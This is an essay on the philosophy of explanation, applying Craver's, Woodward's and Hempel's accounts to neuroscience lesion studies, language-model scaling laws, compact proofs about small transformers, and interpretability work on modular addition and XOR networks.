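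Craver calls an incomplete description of a mechanism a sketch. Some sketches mark their gaps with a question mark or an empty box, while others hide them behind what he calls filler terms, such as "encode", "process" or "inhibit", which sound like activities but may stand for nothing anyone can describe. A description can also be complete and wrong. Hodgkin and Huxley had once proposed that a negatively charged carrier molecule moved sodium across the membrane. When the voltage changed, the moving carriers should have produced a large outward current before the sodium came in, but the experiments showed no sign of one. The carrier hypothesis was what Craver calls a how-possibly model, an account of how parts might produce the phenomenon. Electrical measurements could refute it, but they couldn't identify the how-actually model, which describes the true mechanism.

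Levels of mechanism are related as whole to part, as a nerve cell is to its channels, and most mechanists deny that a whole causes what its own parts do. In *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, Craver and Bechtel analyse apparent causation between levels as ordinary causation within a level combined with the relation of part to whole. When an impulse is said to make a sodium channel open, for example, the voltage around the channel opens it, and the opening is part of the impulse.

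Craver proposed a test, called mutual manipulability, for deciding what belongs to a mechanism. A part belongs if changing what it does changes the behaviour of the whole, and changing the behaviour of the whole changes what the part does. Sodium channels pass the test because blocking them with the poison tetrodotoxin prevents the nerve impulse, and stimulating the fibre to fire opens them. A person's heart fails the test as part of her mechanism for solving crosswords. Stopping her heart would prevent her from solving a crossword, but giving her a crossword hardly changes what her heart does.

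The second half of the test fits poorly with a strict reading of Woodward's definition, under which an intervention on the impulse must affect the channels only through the impulse. The opening of the channels is part of the impulse, so nobody can change the impulse first and the channels afterwards. Experimenters can still use the test as a guide when they stimulate the fibre and record from its channels, but it needs a looser notion of intervention than the one used for barometers and storms.

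### When leaving out detail helps

Craver describes an ideally complete account of a mechanism, which would include everything relevant to every aspect of the phenomenon. He likens it to Railton's ideal text and admits that people would find it useless because they could not keep track of it. On this view, explanations leave things out because of human limits, whereas other philosophers think that leaving things out can make the explanation itself better.

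Michael Strevens gives a procedure for doing so. It starts with all the physical influences on an event, such as a rock breaking a window, and a derivation of the event from them. It then removes or weakens every premise that the derivation can do without. The rock's exact path is removed, for example, because it affects how the window breaks but not whether it does. The premises that remain describe what made a difference. The procedure needs a stopping point, because "either a rock hit the window or there was a sonic boom" also implies that the window broke. Strevens rules this out by requiring that the remaining premises cover only physically similar processes. The encyclopedia raises the question of whether physics provides any principled measure of similarity.

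He also accepts explanations that leave part of the mechanism unexplained. On his view, explaining the impulse by the conductances treats the channels as a black box, which is legitimate, though explaining how the channels work would deepen the explanation.

Levy, in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's achievement?*, goes further and holds that the model explains the behaviour of the whole cell by deliberately abstracting from the molecules. A small calculation shows why this can work. Suppose a patch of membrane has 10,000 potassium channels, each open with probability 0.25 independently of the others. About 2,500 will be open, give or take

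√(10,000 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 43.

The number of open channels stays within a few per cent of 2,500 nearly all the time, so which ones are open makes almost no difference to the current. Listing them would add detail without explaining anything more about the impulse.

Robert Batterman's example is better evidence that omission can improve an explanation. Magnets and fluids are made of very different things, but they behave in strikingly similar ways near certain critical temperatures. Physicists explain the similarity partly by using a technique called renormalisation to show that most of the microscopic differences don't affect this behaviour. Complete molecular histories of a magnet and a fluid would leave the similarity looking like a coincidence.

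Craver asks only for relevant detail, so he can accept much of this. The remaining disagreement is over what the detail must be relevant to. Someone asking why tetrodotoxin stops an impulse needs to know about channels, but someone asking why the voltage overshoots zero can start from the conductances.

### Three games on a simulated chip

In 2002 the biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) retells his joke. An engineer would trace the components and draw a circuit diagram, whereas a biologist would buy a hundred radios, snip one transistor out of each and note which ones buzzed. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried a version of the biologist's plan on a computer chip.

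Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, a processor from the 1970s that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. An earlier team had stripped the chip's casing with acid, photographed the silicon and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors, which act as tiny switches. The team then built a simulation that reproduces the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games, so they studied only the first ten seconds of each.

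Engineers already know how the chip works. It reads an instruction from memory and decodes it. The instruction might be to add the contents of two registers, which hold one byte each. The adder that does this is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether standard neuroscience methods would lead to anything like this account.

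In the lesion experiment, named after the study of damaged brains, the researchers disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511 transistors, one more than the chip has.) Jonas and Kording call it grossly misleading to conclude from these results that some of the 186 are *Donkey Kong* transistors, because the transistors perform simple functions, such as addition, that are not specific to any game.

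Their other methods relied on recordings. Some transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, although none of the five they plotted was directly related to it. Averaging activity over regions of the chip produced rhythms like those of a brain, but on the chip these are by-products. They also used Granger causality, which tests whether the past of one region's signal helps to predict another's. This correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, but for *Pitfall* it did not detect the accumulator's effect on the registers. Finally, they compressed the activity of all 3,510 transistors into six signals, some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory.

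### True answers that don't add up

Recordings unsurprisingly mislead, since they give only correlations. The lesions are harder for causal theories of explanation to handle, because they were interventions and their results were true. Each result is the correct answer to the what-if question of whether a given game would have started if a given transistor had been stuck on. With three games and 3,510 transistors, there are 10,530 correct answers.

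These answers give no reliable guidance about a fourth game, or about what happens when two transistors fail together (there are about 6.2 million possible pairs). An engineer with the design could work out such cases. So Woodward can say that the list of lesions explains something, but very shallowly, because it answers few questions beyond the ones the experimenters asked.

A hypothetical fault shows how a true result can mislead. Suppose a stuck transistor stops the adder from carrying out of the lowest binary place. Then 2 + 1 still gives 3, since 10 + 01 = 11 in binary needs no carry, but 1 + 1 gives 0. If only *Donkey Kong* has to add 1 and 1 before its first picture, only *Donkey Kong* will fail to start. The transistor makes a difference to that game and not to the other two, even though its function is to carry during addition.

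The transistor would also pass the test of mutual manipulability, because disabling it stops *Donkey Kong* from starting, and starting *Donkey Kong* makes it switch. This result is correct, since the transistor is part of the mechanism that starts the game. But the lesions don't reveal what the transistor does in that mechanism or how the parts fit together. The roles belong mostly to groups of transistors, such as registers and adders, and an experimenter who disables one transistor at a time never varies a whole group.

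More data of the same kind would not have helped. The simulation uses the wiring and the rule for a single transistor to derive every picture the games display. Hempel might have accepted such a derivation as an explanation, but it includes all 3,510 transistors and does not mention addition.

### How neuroscientists can reply

Neuroscientists who use these methods can reply that brains differ from processors. Brains evolved, their cells are noisy, and undamaged areas can take over the work of damaged ones. Jonas and Kording raise most of these objections themselves and agree on the need for caution about generalising from one to the other, but they argue that most of the differences make the chip easier to study. It has one type of transistor, it behaves the same way every time, and the experimenter can change anything in it. That seems right, though a method could still suit brains better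 if their regions were more specialised than the chip's transistors. Jonas and Kording consider this possibility and suspect that the specialisation is partly an illusion.

Another reply is that starting a video game is a poor choice of behaviour to study. Good experimenters look for tasks that isolate one function. The lesions would have been much more informative if the chip had only repeated one arithmetical operation. Jonas and Kording accept this, and say that it is difficult to find a task that uses only one function of the brain. Williams and colleagues give similar advice to people who study neural networks, recommending carefully designed tests of unusual cases and of how the behaviour breaks down. Researchers can follow this advice more easily with neural networks, because they can give a network any input.

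A neuroscientist might also want to damage larger pieces. Disabling the whole graphics chip would show that it handles the picture. Jonas and Kording reply that locating a function is only a first step, since it doesn't explain how that part turns its inputs into outputs.

The most helpful reply is that nobody should expect to find an adder without looking for one. Jonas and Kording say that if they had known the chip contained adders, they could have searched for them, and that a hypothesis about the right structure would have been fairly easy to test. Here the hypothesis was available because engineers had designed the chip and documented how it works.

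## A language model's loss: laws and proofs about neural networks

Nobody designs the weights of a language model, so researchers have no design documents like those for Jonas and Kording's chip. But they do have formulas that relate a model's performance to its size and look like laws, and they can derive any of its outputs exactly from the weights and the input. Hempel's covering-law account seems to require laws and derivations like these.

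### Size, data and loss

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln p, which is 0 when p is 1 and grows as p falls. The model's loss on a text is the average over its tokens. An average loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of e⁻², or about 0.135.

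In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (essentially the weights) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. Formulas like this are called scaling laws.

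Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) that the published constants were wrong. They recovered the results of about 240 of the training runs from a graph in the 2022 paper, reading each model's loss from the colour of its point, and refitted the formula.

| | E | A | a | B | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
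| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 |

Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program stopped too early because they averaged the errors over the training runs instead of adding them up. They also rounded b to 0.28 in the paper, which inflates the last term by about 13 per cent for a model trained on 100 billion tokens.

Their best-known model, Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters, and they trained it on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants,

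L = 1.8172 + 482.01/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3478 + 2,085.43/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.3658
≈ 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739.

The 2022 constants give about 1.92.

If the formula is a law, this derivation explains Chinchilla's loss in the same way that the law about light explains the length of a shadow. The formula supports claims about what would have happened with a different N or D, because the researchers chose both for each run and so know what changing them does. For example, it implies that doubling a model's size cuts the middle term by about 21 per cent. But it doesn't hold everywhere. It fits badly for the five models with the fewest training tokens per parameter, and Besiroglu and colleagues cite evidence that the best balance between size and data depends on the quality of the text. The formula is more like the rule for a particular spring than like Newton's laws, so Woodward could accept it as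 explanatory more easily than Hempel could.

### From the loss back to the size

Anyone who knows a model's loss and the amount of training data can rearrange the formula to find the model's size:

N = (A / (L − E − B/D^b))^(1/a) = (482.01 / 0.0815)^(1/0.3478) ≈ 70 billion.

The asymmetry is the same as in the flagpole example, which Besiroglu and colleagues don't discuss. The rearranged derivation uses the same law and equally true premises, but hardly anyone would say that Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters because its loss is 1.97.

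The two tests that worked for the flagpole also work here. Woodward's test is to change the loss directly. If an engineer adds random noise to the finished model's probabilities until its loss rises to 2.1, the rearranged formula gives a size of about 4.8 billion parameters, but the model still has 70 billion. Jansson's test is to see what happens when the conditions for using the law fail. The formula applies only to trained models. An untrained model that chooses among 50,000 tokens gives them all roughly the same probability, so its loss is about ln 50,000, or 10.8, whatever its size. It already has all its parameters, just as the pole has its full height at night.

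### A developer with a target

Developers use scaling laws to plan models, so a model's loss can seem to explain its size after all. Suppose a developer has 1.4 trillion training tokens and wants a loss of 1.97. She solves the scaling law for model size, finds that she needs 70 billion parameters, and builds the model. If someone asks why it has 70 billion, she might say "because that gives a loss of 1.97".

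The case is like van Fraassen's tower, and the same reply works. The developer's wish for a certain loss explains the model's size, but the loss itself doesn't. We can check this with the faulty constants from 2022. Using them, she would have calculated that about 17 billion parameters were enough. According to the corrected formula, a model of that size trained on 1.4 trillion tokens has a loss of about 2.03, so she would have missed her target of 1.97. Her target and the faulty constants would still explain the model's size, even though the model never reached that loss.

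This mistake could have happened in practice. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that the 2022 constants imply training on about 70 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues avoided the mistake with Chinchilla because two other methods had given them a ratio of about 20, which the corrected constants also imply.

### Why the law holds and how far

Deriving Chinchilla's loss from the formula doesn't explain why the formula holds. Besiroglu and colleagues mention several theoretical explanations of scaling laws, including one by Eric Michaud and colleagues. In Michaud's theory, a model learns from a long list of separate skills, a few of which it needs often and most only rarely. Suppose the frequency of the kth skill is proportional to 1/k^(1+a), and a model learns the skills in order, with the number it learns proportional to its size. If a model has learned the first n skills, the frequencies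 of the remaining skills add up to roughly a constant times 1/n^a, which has the same form as the middle term of the scaling law.

This would explain the law by what happens inside the models, much as the kinetic theory explains Boyle's law. However, the theory derives a power law by assuming that the distribution of skills already follows one. The derivation fails if that assumption is false, and even if it is true, one can reasonably ask why skills are distributed this way.

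More recent work examines how far the formula can be trusted. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied the standard fitting procedure to four sets of real training runs, then looked for other constants that matched each set at least as well. They extended the resulting curves to runs that used 300 times as much computing as the largest run in the data. The curves' estimates of the computing needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set.

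Part of this spread comes from poor fitting, since the standard procedure's error was 2 to 180 per cent larger than the smallest possible error. But better fitting doesn't always remove the spread. On an artificial dataset, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves that were both within 1 per cent of the best possible fit but differed by a factor of about 75.

The practical advice seems more secure than the forecasts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the original results under various changes and confirmed the recommended balance of model size and data. This is compatible with Mlodozeniec and Frei's result, because a developer can know how to divide a budget between parameters and tokens without knowing exactly how low the loss will go.

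Hempel requires the laws in an explanation to be true. Several sets of constants entail the observed losses about equally well, and at most one of them is true. Which one is true hardly matters for explaining why a model within the range of the data had the loss it did, since all the curves nearly agree there, but it matters a great deal for what loss a much larger model would have had.

### Deriving an output from the weights

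A scaling law does not explain why a model gives a particular answer, but researchers can look for an explanation in the model's weights. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the name "straightforward explanation" for a record of all the arithmetic a network does on an input. They point out that this record is a formal proof that the network returns output y when given input x.

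The record comes close to Hempel's deductive ideal. It lets us derive with certainty a language model's output, which is a list of probabilities for the next token. It falls short only because a separate program usually picks the token at random according to those probabilities, so we can derive how likely each token is but not which one will be picked.

Hempel's model also requires a general law, and it isn't obvious where to find one. The weights are particular facts about one network, as the planets' masses are about the solar system. A better candidate is the generalisation that whenever this network receives an input x, it returns f(x), where f is the function that its design and weights define. This generalisation has no exceptions. It also implies what the network would have returned for a sentence that nobody typed, so it passes the test that the generalisation about the bald school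 board failed.

But the generalisation could be about a mathematical function or about a computer. If it is about the function, it is true by definition, because a network that returned something else would have different weights or a different design. No observation could count against it, so it lacks the empirical content that Hempel and Oppenheim required. If it is about the computer, it is testable, because a faulty chip might return the wrong number. But then the laws in the explanation are about electronic circuits, and they are the same whether the model answers "Rome" or "Paris".

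A defender of Hempel can say that Newton's laws are also the same whatever orbit a planet follows. But an astronomer needs only a position, a velocity and a few masses to derive a planet's path from those laws. For a language model, the particular conditions include tens of billions of weights, and almost everything specific to the answer is in those conditions.

Like a printout of the weights, the record also fails to separate what made the difference to "Rome" from everything else. For a model with 70 billion parameters, it lists roughly 140 billion multiplications and additions for each token.

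### Proving that a network finds the largest number

Hempel wanted to explain regularities as well as single events. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried to derive a regularity in a network's behaviour from its weights, using as little computation as possible. They reasoned that someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove facts about it without checking every input.

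They trained 151 small transformers, from different random starting weights, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average. Each had a single attention component, which takes a weighted average of information from the four positions. Gross and colleagues found that it gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, and that the network then copies the numbers to its output in proportion to these weights. The largest number therefore usually wins easily. The closest cases should be ones like 39, 39, 40, 39, where the 40 gets only

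3.44 / (3.44 + 3) ≈ 53 per cent

of the weight.

The researchers then wrote 102 proof strategies, each of which takes a network's weights and computes an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. The simplest strategy runs the network on all 64⁴ sequences, or about 16.8 million. A shorter one relies on how attention combines its inputs. For example, the network must be right about the sequence 5, 9, 40, 12 if it is right about every sequence made from 40, 12 and 5, and every sequence made from 40, 12 and 9, with 40 as the largest number and 12 in last place. The proof therefore needs to cover only sequences with at most three different numbers. The shortest strategies use more of the researchers' account of the network, for example by treating the attention weights as depending almost entirely on the size of each number.

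| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | about 140 trillion | 99.9% | about 1 billion |
| At most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% | about 16,000 |
| One of the best shorter proofs | about 2 million | 70.2% | about 8,000 |

The last column gives what Gross and colleagues call unexplained dimensionality. This is how many numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour fully, after accepting the proof's assumptions about the network's structure. The proof that checks every sequence assumes no structure, so someone would have to look up all 64 output scores for each of the 16.8 million sequences.

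Shorter proofs generally give weaker guarantees because they assume the worst about whatever they don't check. For example, a proof might calculate the worst case for each of two parts of the network separately, then add the results. The two worst cases may need different inputs and so never happen together, but the guarantee still has to allow for both at once. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by separating out what the parts have in common. Without this step, their guarantee falls from 70.2 to 34.9 per cent.

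The quality of the explanation also affected the guarantees. In some of the shorter proofs, the researchers replaced the attention calculation with a simplified version that keeps only its strongest pattern. Among proofs of the same kind and length, the guarantees were better for networks that this simplification fitted more closely. This supports using such proofs to judge explanations, though the evidence comes from one very simple task.

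### Errors that multiply

When Gross and colleagues tried to simplify several parts of the calculation at once, each simplification introduced only a small error, and in the actual network the errors mostly didn't build up. But the researchers had no short proof of this, so they had to assume the errors would build up, which made the guarantee worthless.

A calculation with invented figures shows how quickly this happens in a network with many layers. Suppose each layer can make an existing error at most three times larger, and the explanation adds a new error of 0.01 at each layer. Then

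largest possible error after a layer = 3 × largest possible error before it + 0.01.

After ten layers, the largest possible error is about 295, although the explanation is never off by more than 0.01 at any one layer.

Later researchers have tried to extend the method. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), Wu and colleagues studied networks that had learned the operations of mathematical groups, and found that a more detailed explanation gave a better guarantee for a proof of the same length. That paper sets out a general way to turn a crosscoder's features into a proof, in an attempt to avoid writing each proof by hand. A crosscoder is a program that learns one set of features to describe the activations in many layers at once.

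The researchers tried compact proofs on a small language model that writes children's stories. They got a useful guarantee for individual layers but not for the whole model. Part of the difficulty is that several features often affect the same neuron, and the proof has to allow for every way they might combine. When the researchers trained crosscoders to avoid this overlap, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved about 60 per cent of a layer's performance, compared with 10 per cent for an ordinary crosscoder. This makes the model easier to prove things about, but nobody has yet scaled compact proofs to large language models.

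### Valid explanations and good ones

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish between explanations that belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, and explanations that are good. To belong, an explanation has to meet four conditions:

- It is model-level, meaning that it concerns the network and not the larger system around it, such as the program that picks tokens.
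- It is ontic, meaning that it refers to things that really exist in the network.
- It is causal-mechanistic, meaning that it follows the steps from cause to effect without gaps.
- It is falsifiable, meaning that someone could test it and find it wrong.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi illustrate the third condition with a metal rod that gets longer when heated. One could explain this by citing the law that all metals expand when heated. A causal-mechanistic explanation says that the atoms vibrate more and so move further apart on average. By this standard, a scaling law doesn't explain a model's loss mechanistically, because it leaves out everything between the model's size and its loss. The complete record of a network's arithmetic does qualify as a mechanistic explanation, but they don't consider it a good one.

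In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) list explanatory virtues that help identify what is missing. They draw these virtues from Bayesian statistics, Thomas Kuhn, David Deutsch and Hempel, and regard them as signs that an explanation is true. The table shows how the record of the arithmetic measures up to them.

| Virtue | Meaning | Does the record have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and descriptiveness | It fits the data, as a whole and case by case | Yes |
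| Precision and power | It makes definite predictions | Yes |
| Falsifiability | Someone could show it to be wrong | Yes |
| Consistency | It contains no contradictions | Yes |
| Prior probability | It is plausible given background knowledge | No |
| Co-explanation and unification | It accounts for many observations together | No |
| Simplicity | It has few parts or a short description | No |
| Fruitfulness | It predicts new data | No |
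| Being hard to vary | Small changes would make it worse | No |
| Nomologicity | It appeals to general laws or principles | No |

They think simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary matter most. The record is easy to vary because slightly changing a single weight usually has little effect on the network's performance. Compact proofs do well on most of the listed criteria, since their length measures simplicity and their guarantees measure accuracy.

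Ayonrinde and Jaburi also define many of the virtues mathematically, and one definition doesn't do what they want. They measure co-explanation by comparing how probable an explanation E makes all the observations together with how probable it makes each one separately:

co-explanation = log [P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E))].

Suppose we explain why two lamps are both on by saying they share a switch that is on half the time. Each lamp then has a probability of 0.5 of being on, and so does the pair. The pair's probability is twice the product of the separate probabilities (0.5/0.25 = 2), so the explanation scores one bit for connecting the lamps. But if the explanation adds that the switch is on now, all the probabilities are 1 and the score drops to zero. The record of a network's arithmetic scores zero for the same reason, and so would a perfect account of the network's algorithm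 if it predicted every output with certainty. The formula therefore can't show that the algorithm explains more than the record does, and the difference has to come from something else, most likely simplicity.

### Is a shorter description an explanation?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression. They think good explanations compress what we observe by using its regularities. For example, we can reproduce a long list of a pendulum's later positions from its equation and starting position, so we no longer need the list.

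Compression does help with irrelevance. Adding the flagpole's colour to the derivation of its shadow makes the description longer without reproducing anything more about the shadow. Likewise, a description of why John Jones isn't pregnant is shorter without mentioning his birth control pills.

Compression doesn't help with asymmetry. If a table lists the size, training data and loss of 400 models, and the scaling law fits exactly, we can delete the column of losses and recalculate it from the other two. We can also delete the column of sizes and recalculate that from the training data and loss. Both deletions save about the same space, but only the first lets us calculate the loss from the factors that explain it.

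A short description may also fail to give any understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that compressing a file with a program like zip doesn't make it easier to understand. They answer that explanations are the compressions that help people understand. That seems true, but it uses understanding to pick out the right compressions, so compression can't fully explain understanding.

Each of the networks that find the largest number has 8,320 weights. A short training program that generates its own practice examples could, with its random seed, reproduce all those weights exactly on the same computer. The program would be an excellent compression of the network, but someone who read it would learn how the network was produced, not how it finds the largest number.

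Compact proofs avoid this problem because their compactness is measured by the number of operations they take, not by the length of their text. The training program is short, but proving anything with it would require running it and then testing the resulting network on 16.8 million sequences. A proof that takes fewer operations requires some knowledge of how the network works. This is the best reason to think that compact proofs measure something that plain derivation misses.

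Even so, a compact proof is not an explanation. It gives a reason to believe that a network is accurate, which Hempel distinguished from an explanation of why it is accurate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention an extreme case from cryptography, the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Gross and colleagues worked out how their networks use attention before they wrote the proofs, and they say that the proofs gave them no fundamentally new insights. A good explanation can also fail to produce a good proof if small errors that are harmless in practice make the worst case look terrible. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might settle for arguments about what typically happens instead.

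Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends partly on who wants it. Someone who needs a guarantee that a system is safe will want more detail than someone who only wants to steer its behaviour. But they hold that an explanation must also be faithful, meaning that its steps must match the network's activations at each layer. For example, it would be wrong to say that the network sorts the four numbers and returns the last one, because the network never contains a sorted list. This explanation fails even though it is as short as the account in terms of attention and predicts nearly the same outputs.

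## A network that adds: several explanations of one behaviour

An explanation can match a network's inner steps only if someone has found out what those steps are. Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked them out in detail in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) for a small transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, which means it gives the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. For 50 and 80, the right answer is 130 − 113 = 17.

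Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others. Its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

### Adding by rotation

The network represents each number as a point on each of several circles. On one circle, each number is 14/113 of a full turn, or about 44.6 degrees, past the one before. The number 50 lands at 70.1 degrees, after six full turns, and 80 lands at 328.1 degrees. The two angles add up to 398.2 degrees, a full turn plus 38.2 degrees, which is where 17 lands. The network never has to subtract 113, because 113 steps lead back to the starting point.

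It stores each point as a cosine and a sine. To add two angles in this form, it has to multiply, using two identities from school trigonometry. If w = 2π × 14/113, then

cos w(a + b) = cos wa × cos wb − sin wa × sin wb
sin w(a + b) = sin wa × cos wb + cos wa × sin wb

For 50 and 80, these give

cos w(50 + 80) = 0.34 × 0.85 − 0.94 × (−0.53) ≈ 0.79
sin w(50 + 80) = 0.94 × 0.85 + 0.34 × (−0.53) ≈ 0.62

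The attention components and the 512 neurons after them do this part of the work. The final weights then give every possible answer c a score:

cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) × cos wc + sin w(a + b) × sin wc

When c is 17, a + b − c is 113, a whole number of turns, so the score is 1, the highest value a cosine can have.

One circle isn't enough, because 9 and 25 also score 0.998 on this one. The network uses five circles, with steps of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 hundred-and-thirteenths of a turn, and adds up the scores. If all five count equally, some of the totals for 50 + 80 are as follows (the figures are rounded):

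| Answer | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

The strongest rivals are 33 and 1, which get the same total. If someone asks why the network answers 17 rather than 25, we can point to the second and fifth circles, where 25 scores badly. Part of this explanation is mathematical, as with the bridges of Königsberg. We can test whether the network uses the trigonometric identities by intervening on the network, although no one could intervene on the identities themselves.

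### What the ablations show

Nanda and colleagues first found the waves by looking at the network's weights. The waves could have been there without affecting the network's output, so the researchers also changed the network and measured its loss, which was about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ before the changes.

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss sharply, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70 per cent. The neurons' activations also contained ten directions that matched a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only these directions halved the loss, and removing only them raised it to 5.27, worse than guessing at random (ln 113 ≈ 4.73). Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with simple wave formulas raised the loss by 3 per cent and left the accuracy unchanged.

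This is much better evidence than a good fit would be. But it is slightly odd that the network performs better when the researchers remove whatever their account leaves out. The improvement suggests that the leftover parts are mostly harmful noise, and it also shows that the network does not follow the tidy algorithm exactly. The five waves account for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, and the remaining 79 neurons fit the wave formulas less well.

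The account also helps explain the grokking. By tracking the five frequencies during training, Nanda and colleagues found that the network memorised the training pairs in the first 1,400 passes, then gradually built the wave algorithm until about pass 9,400. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only afterwards, as the network lost the memorised answers. They attribute this to weight decay, a part of the training procedure that pushes weights towards zero and so favours solutions that need smaller weights. Barez and colleagues report that later researchers developed this into a theory of competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. The theory correctly predicted a new phenomenon, "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned to generalise goes back to memorising.

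### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some used a different algorithm. They call the algorithm just described the clock and the new one the pizza.

A pizza network also places the numbers on circles, but it then takes the midpoint of the two it is adding. On a clock face, the pairs 1 and 5, 2 and 4, and 8 and 10 all add up to 6 (modulo 12), and their midpoints all lie on the line through 3 and 9. Each sum has its own line, so the network can find the sum from the slice of the circle that contains the midpoint. This method fails for numbers opposite each other, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because their midpoint is always the centre of the clock, whatever their sum.

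The score for an answer c on one circle is therefore

|cos w(a − b)/2| × cos w(a + b − c)

where the first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. If a pizza network used the first circle from the example above, this factor would be 1 for 65 + 65, 0.63 for 50 + 80 and only 0.01 for 67 + 63, though the answer is 17 each time. A clock network would give 17 the same score in all three cases. Pizza networks get round the problem by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite each other on one are usually not opposite on another.

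Zhong and colleagues found the pizza in a network whose attention they had fixed, so that it could not use attention to multiply. They compared it with a standard network:

| | Fixed attention | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Similarity of response to the two inputs | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

Distance irrelevance is close to 0 when the right answer's score depends mainly on a − b, as the pizza formula implies. The second row compares how the score responds to small changes in each number's representation. A pizza network adds the two representations first, so it should respond to both in the same way. After the researchers isolated single circles, the pizza formula also accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the first network's scores, compared with 75 per cent for the clock formula.

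Both networks add correctly, so nobody could tell from their answers which algorithm each one uses. Nobody could work it out from the task either, even though addition is simple. Zhong and colleagues also found networks that run several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and others that don't use circles.

The circle is the best-established part of the account, since *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies of modular addition that found it. The clock and pizza algorithms may not be as different as their names. According to *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), groups of neurons form the same disc-shaped pattern in both kinds of network, and the scores of both depend on a − b. If so, a researcher could reasonably call them two versions of one algorithm, but would have to say how much detail an algorithm includes.

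### Forty-five thousand explanations of XOR

The clock and the pizza belong to different networks. It would be more troubling if a single network had several conflicting explanations that all passed the same tests. An explanation is identifiable if the evidence and stated assumptions rule out every other explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, took the term from statistics and asked whether the usual standards for explaining networks guarantee that an explanation is identifiable.

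The networks were small enough to search exhaustively. One had two inputs, two layers of three neurons each and one output. It computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs, A and B, is 1. A network can build XOR from simpler steps in more than one way. For example, it could combine "A or B" with "not both", or "A without B" with "B without A".

Méloux and colleagues tried the two strategies that researchers use. The first is to find a circuit and then interpret it. A circuit passed if it got every answer right when they ran it without the rest of the network. An interpretation passed if it assigned each neuron a logical operation consistent with the neuron's inputs and activations. They found 85 circuits that passed, with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in all.

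A neuron can have more than one interpretation. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. If we count anything above 0.25 as "on", the neuron computes "or". If we count only values above 0.75, it computes "and". The rest of the explanation has to fit whichever threshold we choose, but often it can be made to fit either.

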